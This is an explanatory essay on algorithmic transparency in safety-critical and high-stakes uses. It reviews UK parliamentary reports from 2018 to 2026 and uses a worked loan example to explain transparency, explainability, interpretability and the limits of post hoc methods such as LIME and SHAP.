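# Algorithmic transparency in safety-critical sectors: is full technical disclosure useful?

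## What does full technical transparency mean?

Algorithmic transparency means disclosing how an automated system works and how it arrives at its outputs. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, and courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. Other systems read medical scans or steer cars. Legislators have argued for years over how much the makers should have to reveal. In *AI in the UK* (2018), a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, concluded that full technical transparency may be impossible for some AI systems and unhelpful in many cases, but that technical transparency is "imperative" in certain safety-critical ones. People use these terms loosely, and whether the committee was right depends a good deal on what they mean.

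### Written rules and learned models

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output. Source code is that procedure written in a programming language for a computer to run. In conventional software, people decide the rules. A bank might tell its programmers to reject loan applicants whose debts exceed half their annual income. Anyone who can read the code can find that rule and ask the bank to defend it.

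The Royal Society's policy briefing *Explainable AI* (2019) contrasts hard-coded rules with machine learning, in which developers give a system a task and many examples. For a loan system, these examples, known as training data, might be the records of several thousand past borrowers, each with a label showing whether the borrower repaid. A training program makes predictions from the records, compares them with the labels, and repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers to reduce the errors. The final numbers are the model weights. The trained model consists of these weights and the formula that uses them. Programmers do not choose the weights, and the source code need not contain them.

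An inspector can therefore find out less by reading the code of a learned system than by reading the code of a conventional one. According to *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (*Internet Policy Review*, 2020), programmers very rarely write discrimination into the code, and a code review will probably miss discrimination that arises from the way the data and the learning process interact. Larger models are also harder to inspect. A simple loan model may have two weights, while GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion.

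### Transparency, explainability, interpretability

Technical transparency means disclosing a system's source code, model weights, training data and design documents. Developers can release some of these and withhold the rest, as they usually do with language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "open-weight" for models whose weights are publicly available. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the tokenizer (which cuts text into pieces the model can process), enough code to run the model and a full description of its architecture. But most releases that people call "open source" include neither the datasets nor the training pipeline, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. An expert can run such a model and inspect all its weights without learning what the developer trained it on.

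Full technical transparency is disclosure complete enough for an expert to trace how a system produced any given output. Publishing the code does not guarantee that. The House of Lords committee, drawing on evidence from the roboticist Alan Winfield, warned that access to source code will not necessarily show why a system made a particular decision. The code does not include the data that the system received on that occasion. Language models also choose each successive piece of text partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. To retrace one answer, the expert would also need a record of the random draws.

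Explainability and interpretability concern what a person can understand, regardless of how much the developer has released. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) was published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. It defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, for example why the model recommended accepting an application. It defines interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it reached that recommendation.

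The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly reverses the two terms. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework NIST is now revising, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, while interpretability concerns why it made that decision and what the decision means for the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the clash in a footnote, but it deserves more prominence because it could change what a rule requires. Suppose a regulator orders a bank to make its loan model "interpretable". In NIST's sense, the bank might comply by telling each customer why the model refused them. In the other sense, the bank would need a model whose workings its staff can follow, and might have to replace the one it has.

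As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define the terms, every interpretable model is explainable, but the reverse is not true. When a model is too complicated to follow, developers can use a separate method to explain an output after the model has produced it. This is called a post hoc explanation, and it does not make the model any simpler. One type is the counterfactual explanation, which describes what change in the input would have changed the output.

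The term "black box" can describe a model that is too complicated to understand. As the Royal Society notes, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, it can also refer to a proprietary model that outsiders may not inspect. A company that publishes a model's billions of weights makes it open to inspection, but the model remains just as complicated.

### A refused loan

An invented lender shows how much each kind of disclosure delivers. It scores applicants by the formula

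Score = 2 × income − 3 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores 30 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 14 scores 60 − 42 = 18, and the lender refuses the loan. Suppose that a training program found the 2 and the −3 in the records of past borrowers, and that the managers picked the cut-off of 30 themselves.

An expert reading the source code would learn that the program takes two inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with 30. The expert could then rule out any direct use of age or address. But the weights are in a separate file, and without them the expert could not tell how heavily debt counts, or even whether it counts against the applicant.

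With the weights, the expert can reproduce the score of 18 and see that every extra £1,000 of debt cancels out £1,500 of income. For a model this small, the code, the weights and the applicant's inputs amount to full technical transparency, because anyone can use them to calculate any output by hand. But they don't explain why the training program produced weights of 2 and −3. The code and the weights also don't show whether the inputs are correct. If a clerk typed 14 for an applicant who really owes 9, the correct score is 60 − 27 = 33 and the lender should have approved the loan.

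The design documents might record where the lender got its past loans, which borrowers it left out, what tests it ran and why the managers chose 30. An expert could learn from them that all the borrowers lived in one prosperous region, which would be a reason to distrust the weights elsewhere. But the documents would not contain this applicant's score, and they describe the system the developers meant to build, which may differ from the one that is running.

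With a counterfactual explanation, the applicant would learn that an income of 36, or a debt of 10, would have meant approval. (72 − 42 and 60 − 30 both equal 30.) Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that such statements may suit laypeople better than technical detail. These statements give the applicant something to aim for, and a person who owes 9 would notice that "a debt of 10" makes no sense. But the explanation is selective. An income of 33 with a debt of 12 would also have worked, as would many other combinations, and somebody had to decide which to mention. The applicant also cannot judge from it whether the formula is fair.

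Finding a disparity between groups requires looking at many applicants together. Suppose that, among people who would have repaid, a lender refuses one in ten from one district and three in ten from another. A person could study the code, the weights, the documents and the counterfactual and still miss this, because the formula never mentions districts. The Royal Society describes how a criminal justice risk tool can leave out ethnicity and still disadvantage a minority through information that correlates with it, such as a postcode. In lending, income and debt can have the same effect. Error rates by group reveal the disparity but not its cause, and they do not explain an individual applicant's refusal. They are also hard to measure in lending, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

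An audit, a structured examination of a system against stated criteria by someone other than its builders, can combine several of these. What it can reveal depends heavily on the auditor's access. Black-box access allows the auditor to examine only inputs and outputs, while white-box access also opens the code, the weights and the internal activity. For the invented lender the difference hardly matters. If the system returns scores, and the auditor knows that each score is just a weighted sum of income and debt, two queries reveal both weights. An income of 1 with no debt scores 2, and a debt of 1 with no income scores −3. Nobody can recover the weights of a large neural network from so few queries.

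### Before use and after use

Kinds of transparency also differ in when people can learn how a system makes decisions. Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law at Queen Mary University of London, told the House of Lords committee that a law requiring transparency must specify whether it means *ex ante* or *ex post* transparency. *Ex ante* transparency means that the decision-making process can be explained before the system is used. With *ex post* transparency, the process isn't known in advance, but people can discover it afterwards by testing how the system performs in the same circumstances.

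The invented lender could offer ex ante transparency by publishing the formula before the first application arrives. It could offer ex post transparency by letting an investigator rerun the refused application with debts of 13, 12, 11 and 10, which would be approved only at 10. The investigator would not need the code, but the lender would need to have kept the inputs and the exact version of the model, since a test on a retrained model would be a test of a different system.

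Reed (2018), in *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?*, argues that ex post transparency is enough where the main aim is to compensate the victims of wrong decisions. Ex ante transparency is harder to achieve and can limit the use of technologies such as neural networks, so Reed would have regulators demand it only where a system puts fundamental rights at risk or where society needs reassurance that the technology is safe. This division is sensible for losses that money can compensate, but it is less useful for machines that can kill, because almost any of them might fall under the second exception and Reed does not specify how much reassurance society is owed. Knowing how a system behaves under test is also weaker than being able to trace its outputs, so ex post transparency in Reed's sense can fall well short of full technical transparency.

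### Who needs to know what

Five audiences recur in these debates: developers, users, affected people, regulators and investigators. A loan officer who consults an applicant's score is a user, as is the owner of a driverless car, while the applicant and a pedestrian in front of the car are affected people.

Different people need different information about a model. A developer who wants to fix it has to know how it behaves across all cases, whereas a refused applicant cares about their own. Similarly, the House of Lords committee noted that a car's owner may ask why it took a certain route, while a crash investigator will want far more detail. The statistician David Spiegelhalter warned the committee that telling "everybody everything" could be actively unhelpful.

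*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard for autonomous systems that turns this idea into something an assessor can check. The IEEE, an engineers' professional body, has since issued the standard as IEEE 7001-2021. The draft grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for each audience. An ordinary user might be able to ask a care robot why it did something and get a plain answer. Safety certifiers need, at the least, documents showing how the maker tested the system. At higher levels they may need the source code, everything required to repeat the tests, and details of where the training data came from. Accident investigators need a record of the events before the accident, like the one from an aircraft's flight recorder, and ideally a record of the system's internal decision-making. The draft adds lawyers and expert witnesses to the usual five audiences,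 and it omits developers because they have to comply with it.

The draft also defines transparency so that information counts only if it is honest, bears on the causes of what the system did, and comes in a form meaningful to the person who receives it. Technical disclosure can fall short of this definition. For example, a bank that gave its source code to an applicant who couldn't understand it would not have been transparent. Rules that give different information to regulators, deployers, affected people and the public are called tiered disclosure.

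The provider builds or sells a system, and the deployer puts it to use, often without fully understanding it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models. Regulators may ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Code and weights can be part of that evidence, but someone still has to explain how the evidence shows that the system is safe enough.

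### Safety-critical and high-stakes uses

A use of an algorithm is safety-critical if failure can kill or injure people. It is high-stakes if an error can harm someone's health, liberty, income or rights. Every safety-critical use is therefore also high-stakes, but the invented lender's use is only high-stakes.

Official documents tend to blur the two terms. Witnesses to the House of Lords inquiry discussed restricting unintelligible systems in "important or safety-critical domains", and the committee's single list of their examples includes autonomous vehicles, weapons, healthcare, the courts and personal loans. Yet its conclusion mentions only safety-critical scenarios, so it is unclear whether courts and lenders are covered. NIST reserves its most thorough risk management for dangers of serious injury or death, but its example of severe stakes for transparency is "life and liberty", which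 would include prison sentences. Others stretch the narrower term. Winfield, in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), wanted to count even search engines as safety-critical, arguing that false information about subjects such as global warming reaches very large numbers of people. If search engines qualify, it is hard to name a widely used system that does not, and regulators can no longer use the label to decide where to demand more transparency.

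The purpose of disclosure depends partly on whether a system's performance can be checked against outcomes. Engineers can test a braking system on a track and count its failures, so evidence of performance can settle much of the argument about whether it is safe. But when a court jails a defendant based on a risk score, it never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. The defendant has to contest the reasons for the decision, which is possible only if someone can state them.

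## Which domains have official reviews singled out?

In 2018, a House of Lords committee listed five areas in which AI systems might need to be highly intelligible: judicial and legal affairs, healthcare, some financial products such as personal loans and insurance, autonomous vehicles, and weapons. Because its witnesses sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, the committee used "intelligibility" for the whole problem, then distinguished two ways of addressing it, technical transparency and explainability.

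The committee took its five examples from witnesses. Its footnotes cite twelve written submissions. Four concern healthcare, including one from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in the UK. The only submission on finance came from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Amnesty International raised the issue of weapons, and one of the three submissions on courts and the law came from Ocado, an online supermarket. In this passage, the committee did not explain why it included each area or why it left out recruitment and welfare benefits, where an error can leave someone without an income. The list is a fair record of what worried some witnesses, but it is weak evidence that these five areas need transparency more than others do.

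Witnesses also disagreed about what to require of AI in critical uses. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh considered the decisions of deep learning systems (neural networks with many layers of calculation) "completely unintelligible" and proposed that regulators license critical systems only if they pass standardised tests, however those systems work. Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia told the committee that people already rely every day on systems too complex to grasp as a whole, which engineers can break into pieces and test. Others thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers, whose reasoning can also be impenetrable. Someone could therefore agree that all five areas are critical and still prefer testing to transparency.

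### Do the Lords' two conclusions fit together?

The committee concludes in paragraph 99 that full technical transparency is often impossible or unhelpful, but that technical transparency is imperative in particular safety-critical scenarios. It says regulators in those scenarios must have the power to mandate "more transparent forms of AI", even if this makes the systems less powerful or accurate.

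The word "full" appears only in the first half of this conclusion, so the committee never called full technical transparency imperative. The power it wanted for regulators would let them tell the maker of a neural network to use a different kind of model, not to disclose the network's code and weights. The committee had heard, for example, that decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of explicit questions, are usually easier to understand than deep neural networks, but that the networks can be more accurate if they have the right data.

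In paragraph 105, the committee said it expected explainability to be more useful to citizens and consumers in most cases. The committee considered it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could have a substantial impact on an individual's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Developers could not yet produce thorough explanations for deep neural networks, so it accepted that some uses of them might have to be delayed.

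This second conclusion, in paragraph 105, covers courts and lenders, which paragraph 99 left in doubt, because a prison sentence or a refused mortgage can have a substantial impact on someone's life. The two paragraphs conflict where they overlap, as with a neural network that reads chest scans. Under paragraph 99, the medical regulator can either insist on a simpler model or allow the network because it misses fewer cancers. Under paragraph 105, the hospital can't use the network until its decisions can be explained, regardless of its accuracy, because a missed cancer has a substantial impact. Almost every safety-critical system can have such an impact on somebody, so a strict reading of paragraph 105 leaves regulators few chances to use the discretion that paragraph 99 gives them.

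Most of the conflict disappears under a looser reading, in which an explanation is satisfactory if a doctor or patient can understand and question it. The hospital might then supply one without anyone tracing the network's calculations. The committee did not define "full" or "satisfactory", but its remark that some neural networks might have to be delayed suggests that it wanted more than this.

The report also left enforcement vague. In paragraph 106 it asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a new government advisory body, to work with other expert organisations on guidance about intelligibility, and said that developers should seek to adopt it. The report's summary is milder than paragraph 105, warning only that regulators "may need to step in" and prohibit opaque technology if companies do not improve. *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a briefing, softened the rule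 further by restating it as a bar on systems that cannot produce "an explanation", without the demand that the explanation be full and satisfactory.

### The government's objection

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (June 2018) agreed that transparency was important. But it warned that too much emphasis on transparency could deter AI development, and that transparency could be "prohibitively difficult" in cases such as deep learning.

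The health department raised the most specific objection. It said that many of the most important medical uses of AI, including diagnostics, would rely on deep learning. Accepting the committee's recommendation could therefore interfere with work already under way, and patients might miss out on an important part of their care. The department did not say which conclusion it meant, but its objection is much stronger against paragraph 105, which could keep a useful system out of hospitals, than against paragraph 99, which would give a regulator the choice.

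The health department preferred techniques that "mitigate or bypass the black box problem", and suggested counterfactual explanations and accounts of how heavily an algorithm weighs each input. In effect, it adopted the looser reading of a satisfactory explanation. That may be reasonable for a system that uses a patient's age and blood pressure. It is less clearly reasonable for a system that analyses scans, because the inputs are pixels and a doctor learns little from knowing which pixels would have changed the answer.

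The government's reply has two larger gaps. The government did not estimate the benefits that patients could lose, so nobody could judge from the reply how much transparency would be worth giving up to keep them. It also did not address whether regulators should have the power described in paragraph 99, which was the practical question for most of the five areas. Health was the only one of the five that it discussed in answering these recommendations.

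### The Commons committee and the people on the receiving end

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Algorithms in decision-making* in May 2018, five weeks after the Lords report. Its scope was wider than that of the Lords report. Its summary lists finance, the legal sector, criminal justice, education, healthcare, recruitment, lending and social media advertising as areas of algorithmic decision-making, and mentions plans for driverless cars.

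The MPs were concerned about uses in which the organisation applying an algorithm may benefit more than the people subject to it, citing some criminal justice uses as an example. *Algorithms in decision-making* describes how Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used an algorithm to help decide whether a suspect could be eligible for a deferred prosecution. The MPs' concern gives a reason for treating some domains differently, which the Lords' list does not. A hospital and its patient both want the correct diagnosis, but a suspect cannot assume that the police share their interest in a low risk score, and so has more need of an explanation they can contest.

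The MPs recommended that the government publish, by default, explanations of how algorithms work when they affect people's rights and liberties. They asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to examine how to require explanations good enough for a reasonable person to challenge the decision. This standard is more usable than "full and satisfactory" because it specifies what the explanation is for. But a general account of an algorithm does not explain a particular decision, and it would not reveal an error such as a mistyped debt.

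The committee was inconsistent about how much transparency it wanted. Its conclusions make publishing explanations the default where rights and liberties are at stake, but its summary says algorithms should by default be "transparent" when they "affect the public", which would cover nearly everything a government does. Where an algorithm might significantly harm people or their rights, the MPs wanted both an explanation and "as much transparency as possible". They recognised that private developers might object on grounds of commercial confidentiality, and suggested removing the sensitive parts before release.

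The committee was more cautious about a legal right to explanation. It called such a right a key part of accountability, but asked only that the Centre and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, consider new safeguards when they reviewed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It was firmer that the government should "produce, publish, and maintain" a list of where central government used algorithms with significant impacts, including planned projects, and that a minister should oversee these algorithms.

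The government responded on 10 September 2018. Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'* reported that the response contained no plans for legally binding measures to let citizens challenge algorithmic decisions, and no commitment to a list of algorithms or a responsible minister. According to UKAuthority's *Government swerves MPs call for algorithm list*, the government neither accepted nor rejected the list.

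### From a list of algorithms to a recording standard

A list of algorithms discloses less than source code or explanations, but people cannot ask for an explanation of an algorithm they have never heard of. In early 2020 a review by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official ethics body, found that the government was "failing on openness". According to *UK AI and Public Standards* (2021), the review also found that it was too difficult to find out where the government was using machine learning. The review judged that fears about black boxes "may be overstated" and that explainable AI was a realistic goal for the public sector. This was much more optimistic than the government's reply to the Lords two years earlier, but that reply was about deep learning in medicine, while the review looked at public services in general.

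In November 2021 the government published the first version of what is now the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies set out how and why they use an algorithmic tool. A public repository holds the completed records. The standard does much of what the MPs had wanted their list to do, but the ministerial *2021 Statement on the Standard for Algorithmic Transparency* (Ellis, 2021) instead traced it to a commitment in the National Data Strategy. The statement also cited calls for transparency from research bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

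Uptake was slow at first. Public bodies piloted the standard in the first half of 2022, which led to six published reports on its use in central administrations, police forces and regulators, according to an account by the standard's developers for OECD OPSI, an observatory of public sector innovation. A revised version followed in January 2023. UKAuthority's *Whitehall departments to conform to algorithm transparency standard* reported that a year later the government announced it would require all departments to use the standard and extend it across the broader public sector over time.

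*Designing transparency for government AI*, published on the OECD's AI policy site in 2026, dates the obligation to 2025 and says that it covers central departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers). It counts 125 published records, with more in preparation. The government also kept its promise that, by the end of 2025, departments would publish records for all the tools within the standard's scope that they had identified by March of that year.

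These figures are an advance on six reports, but they do not show how complete the repository is. The target excluded the departments' associated public bodies and covered only tools that departments had already identified. Without a count of all the tools in use, nobody can say what share the 125 records represent. The records also fall well short of technical transparency, since they can describe a tool's purpose and workings without including its code, weights or training data.

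*Designing transparency for government AI* cites past failures in support of the standard, including the algorithm that estimated British exam grades in 2020 and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which generated false welfare debts. It argues that publishing information earlier could have reduced some of the harm. This is plausible, because outsiders might have spotted the flaws before the tools went live, but the paper describes no case in which a published record led anyone to correct a tool.

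A public repository also does little for people who do not know to look in it. The legal charity Public Law Project told the Commons Public Accounts Committee that individuals should receive a notice whenever an automated tool has made a decision affecting them. Such a notice would bring the information to the people who have a reason to use it. The charity's *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust Commons committee warns* also calls for statutory transparency duties and for organisations to update their disclosures whenever a tool changes significantly.

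### From sectors to human rights

Other committees later took up parts of the 2018 agenda. Lords committees reported on new technologies in the justice system in 2022 and on AI in weapons in 2023, and the Commons science committee reported on the governance of AI in 2024. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, then decided to examine every sector, reasoning that AI is a general-purpose technology. It opened its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence.

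*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, selected its examples by the rights at risk, chiefly equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. They include tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, tools that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and facial recognition in public places. At least the second of these would have fallen outside the Lords' 2018 list. The committee was concerned about transparency because it is often unclear why an AI system produced a result, and because people often do not know that AI has been used in a way that affects them.

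In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a dedicated AI Bill that sorts systems by risk. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before use, and transparency would be mandatory from development to deployment. The committee found that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Eight years earlier, the Lords wanted regulators in safety-critical domains to be able to go further and dictate the kind of AI used.

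*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes wording under which organisations deploying AI with significant effects on people would have to provide "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". This sounds like the Lords' paragraph 105 but would be much easier to meet, because it covers a system's purpose, whereas the Lords wanted the reasons for its decisions. A prison could tell an inmate that it uses AI to assess risk without anyone knowing why that inmate's score was high.

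A law that classifies uses by their effects can cover harms that nobody thought to list, but someone must then decide which uses are high-risk, and companies will have a strong incentive to argue that theirs are not. The committee would leave much of the detail to codes of practice. Rijo reports that it suggested the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for the duties of developers and deployers to check their systems for risks.

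The reviews agree most clearly about decisions that people make with a computer's help. The GDPR's safeguards apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. Michael Veale, then a researcher at University College London, pointed out to the Lords committee that few highly significant decisions are fully automated, and recommended a wider rule like France's, which covers public decisions taken "on the basis of" an algorithm. The Commons committee saw the same gap where an official rubber-stamps the output, and in 2026 the human rights committee concluded that having a "human in the loop" is not enough on its own. In several of the domains on the Lords' list, a person makes the final decision, such as a judge who reads a risk score or a doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis, so a rule confined to full automation could exempt the uses that most concerned the witnesses.

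None of the human rights committee's proposals is yet law. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models, but no bill had appeared by the time the committee reported. On 2 December 2026, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek common international safeguards before introducing a domestic AI law.

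| Review | Domain | Reason given | Transparency sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses to the House of Lords committee, 2018 | Courts and law, healthcare, some finance, autonomous vehicles, weapons | None given for each area in the committee's list | A high degree of intelligibility |
| House of Lords committee, paragraph 99 | Particular safety-critical scenarios | None beyond their being safety-critical | Power for regulators to mandate more transparent kinds of AI |
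| House of Lords committee, paragraph 105 | Any use with a substantial impact on an individual's life | AI must be intelligible to become a trusted tool | A full and satisfactory explanation, or no deployment |
| Commons science committee, *Algorithms in decision-making*, 2018 | Algorithms affecting rights and liberties | People should be able to challenge decisions | Published explanations by default |
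| The same committee | Central government algorithms with significant impacts | Openness, and easier private sector involvement | A public list |
| Committee on Standards in Public Life, *UK AI and Public Standards*, 2020 | Public sector | Public accountability | Openness about where government uses AI, and explainable systems |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026 | Systems with significant effects on individuals, groups or communities | People do not know that AI affects them and struggle to get redress | A statement of when and how an organisation uses AI |

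## Can a modern AI system be fully explained?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has the code, weights, training data and design documents for all of them. Yet its interpretability researchers write on the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread* that, with modern large language models, "nobody really knows how they work internally". No disclosure rule could give a regulator more than Anthropic already has, so secrecy cannot be the only obstacle to explaining these systems.

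### Why the weights do not explain an answer

A neural network consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the results. In a common design, the unit passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose the invented lender replaced its formula with a network in which one unit calculates income − 2 × debt, in thousands of pounds, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. For an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 14, the unit passes on 2, and another £1,000 of debt would cut that to zero. For an applicant with the same income and a debt of 20, the result is −10, so the unit passes on zero, and £1,000 more or less debt makes no difference, even though the weight on debt is still −2. In a large network, the effect of a weight also depends on thousands of other units, so nobody can work it out from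 the weight alone.

The source code is even less informative. It mostly contains instructions to multiply and add, and much the same code could run a network that scores loans or one that detects tumours.

An expert with the code, the weights, the exact input and a record of any random draws can replay the whole calculation, so full technical transparency is possible in a literal sense even for a very large network. But GPT-3 performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each piece of text it produces. A person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 5,500 years to check a single piece, and the resulting numbers would not explain why the model produced it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules. They add that a language model's future behaviour is hard to assess even when its weights are public.

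### LIME fits a simple model near one case

Post hoc methods are meant to replace the full calculation with something short enough to read, usually a list of the inputs that mattered most. Two of the most popular, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), need only black-box access.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of one case and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum, to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in this simple model are the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which compares LIME and SHAP on US census records, used 5,000 altered copies for each LIME explanation.

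For the same model and patient, LIME's result depends on how far the copies stray from the original. Suppose a hospital's model gives a risk score of 10 to anyone with a temperature up to 38°C, and adds 20 points for each degree above that. For a patient at 37.5°C, copies within 0.3 degrees would all score 10, and LIME would report that temperature has no effect. If the copies varied by up to two degrees, some would be above 38°C, and LIME would report that temperature raises the risk. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) credits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola with showing in 2018 that local explanations are sensitive to this choice of neighbourhood.

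### SHAP shares out the credit

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a game-theory method for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages those changes over every possible order.

Suppose a model outputs 0 with neither of two inputs, 10 with input A alone, 20 with input B alone, and 50 with both. If A comes first, it adds 10 and B then adds 40. If B comes first, it adds 20 and A then adds 30.

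| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| B, then A | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Average | 20 | 30 | 50 |

SHAP therefore assigns 20 to A and 30 to B. Together, the two inputs produce 20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits this extra 20 equally. That is a reasonable convention, but a reader who sees only "A: 20, B: 30" cannot tell that part of each number comes from the combination. The number of possible orders also grows quickly, reaching 3,628,800 for ten inputs, so SHAP programs estimate the averages for most complex models.

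Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a background set of other cases. This creates a further difficulty, because the choice of background set can change the explanation. The invented lender's formula was 2 × income − 3 × debt, and the refused applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 14, scored 18. If the people in the background set have an average income of 40 and an average debt of 10, their average score is 50. SHAP attributes −20 to income and −12 to debt, so low income looks like the main reason for the refusal. If the averages are instead 32 and 6, the average score is 46. SHAP attributes −4 to income and −24 to debt, so debt looks like the main reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

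LIME would recover the formula's weights, 2 and −3, and a loan officer might conclude from them that debt matters more. Someone using SHAP with the first background would conclude that income matters more. Both outputs are accurate, but LIME estimates how much the score changes per £1,000, while SHAP divides the gap in score between this applicant and a comparison group. Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that explanation methods often disagree about the same model. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), practitioners cannot reliably resolve such disagreements.

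### Explanations that do not match the model

Some early explanation methods barely depended on the model. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, erasing everything it had learned. A map that reflected what the network had learned should have changed completely. Some methods' maps did change, but others, such as those from guided backpropagation, stayed much the same and largely traced the edges of objects. A doctor could have found such a map convincing because it outlined the right organ, even if the network had learned nothing about organs.

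Developers can also design a model to fool explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP. These tools test a model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike any real case, such as an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 90. A dishonest provider can build a system that recognises these artificial cases and treats them fairly while applying a biased rule to real people. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this attack in 2020. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* notes that an adversary can hide a biased model behind "benign-looking" explanations. So a regulator should not accept a provider's own LIME or SHAP results as proof that its system is fair. Access to the code could help, because an inspector might find the part that switches between the two rules.

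Tests from 2025 and 2026 found problems even with explanations of models that weren't built to mislead. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checked whether explanations were faithful to a range of models that performed about equally well. SHAP and LIME each failed 6% of the time on data about Californian house prices, but on data about wine quality, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. Both methods did far better than random attributions, so they pick up something real about the models. But a method's good score on one dataset is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

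Small changes to a case can also alter the explanation a lot. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) measured this for a neural network and found that the average robustness scores of LIME and SHAP fell below 0.50, the paper's threshold for high instability. DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internal calculations, scored much higher. This is some evidence that white-box access allows steadier explanations, although a steady explanation can still be wrong.

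SHAP can even give different explanations for the same prediction when it is run more than once. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found such differences, including for predictions in which the model was highly confident. An earlier study that it cites found that using a background set of 1,000 cases instead of 100 made SHAP more stable but took more computation. A bank could reduce the problem by paying for more computation, but that would not determine which background set is right.

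### What the theorems rule out

Mathematicians have proved that better engineering will not fix some of these faults. The most important result, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), covers methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the credits it gives to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background set. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the credit it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

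Suppose a model scores applicants using only income, and gives one applicant 60 when the average score is 50. Under completeness, SHAP must assign +10 to income, whether the score is rising, falling or flat at the applicant's level of income. The applicant therefore can't learn from the +10 whether earning more would raise the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take any two rival descriptions of how a model responds to small changes in an input, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for typical neural networks, then there are two models that fit the rival descriptions but receive the same attribution. Anyone who relies on the attribution to tell them apart faces the limit

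sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Here sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling out one that is absent, each measured on the model where it is lowest. A coin toss, which ignores the model, also scores exactly 1.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so real models might be easier to explain. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets. They tested whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients could show which direction to move an input to raise the output, and whether the methods could show if the output depended on that input at all. Both methods performed close to random guessing. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

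SHAP still correctly divides the difference between one prediction and the average among the inputs, which may help a developer find an input with a suspiciously large effect. But people usually want an explanation so they can learn what would happen if something were different, and they can't reliably learn this from SHAP.

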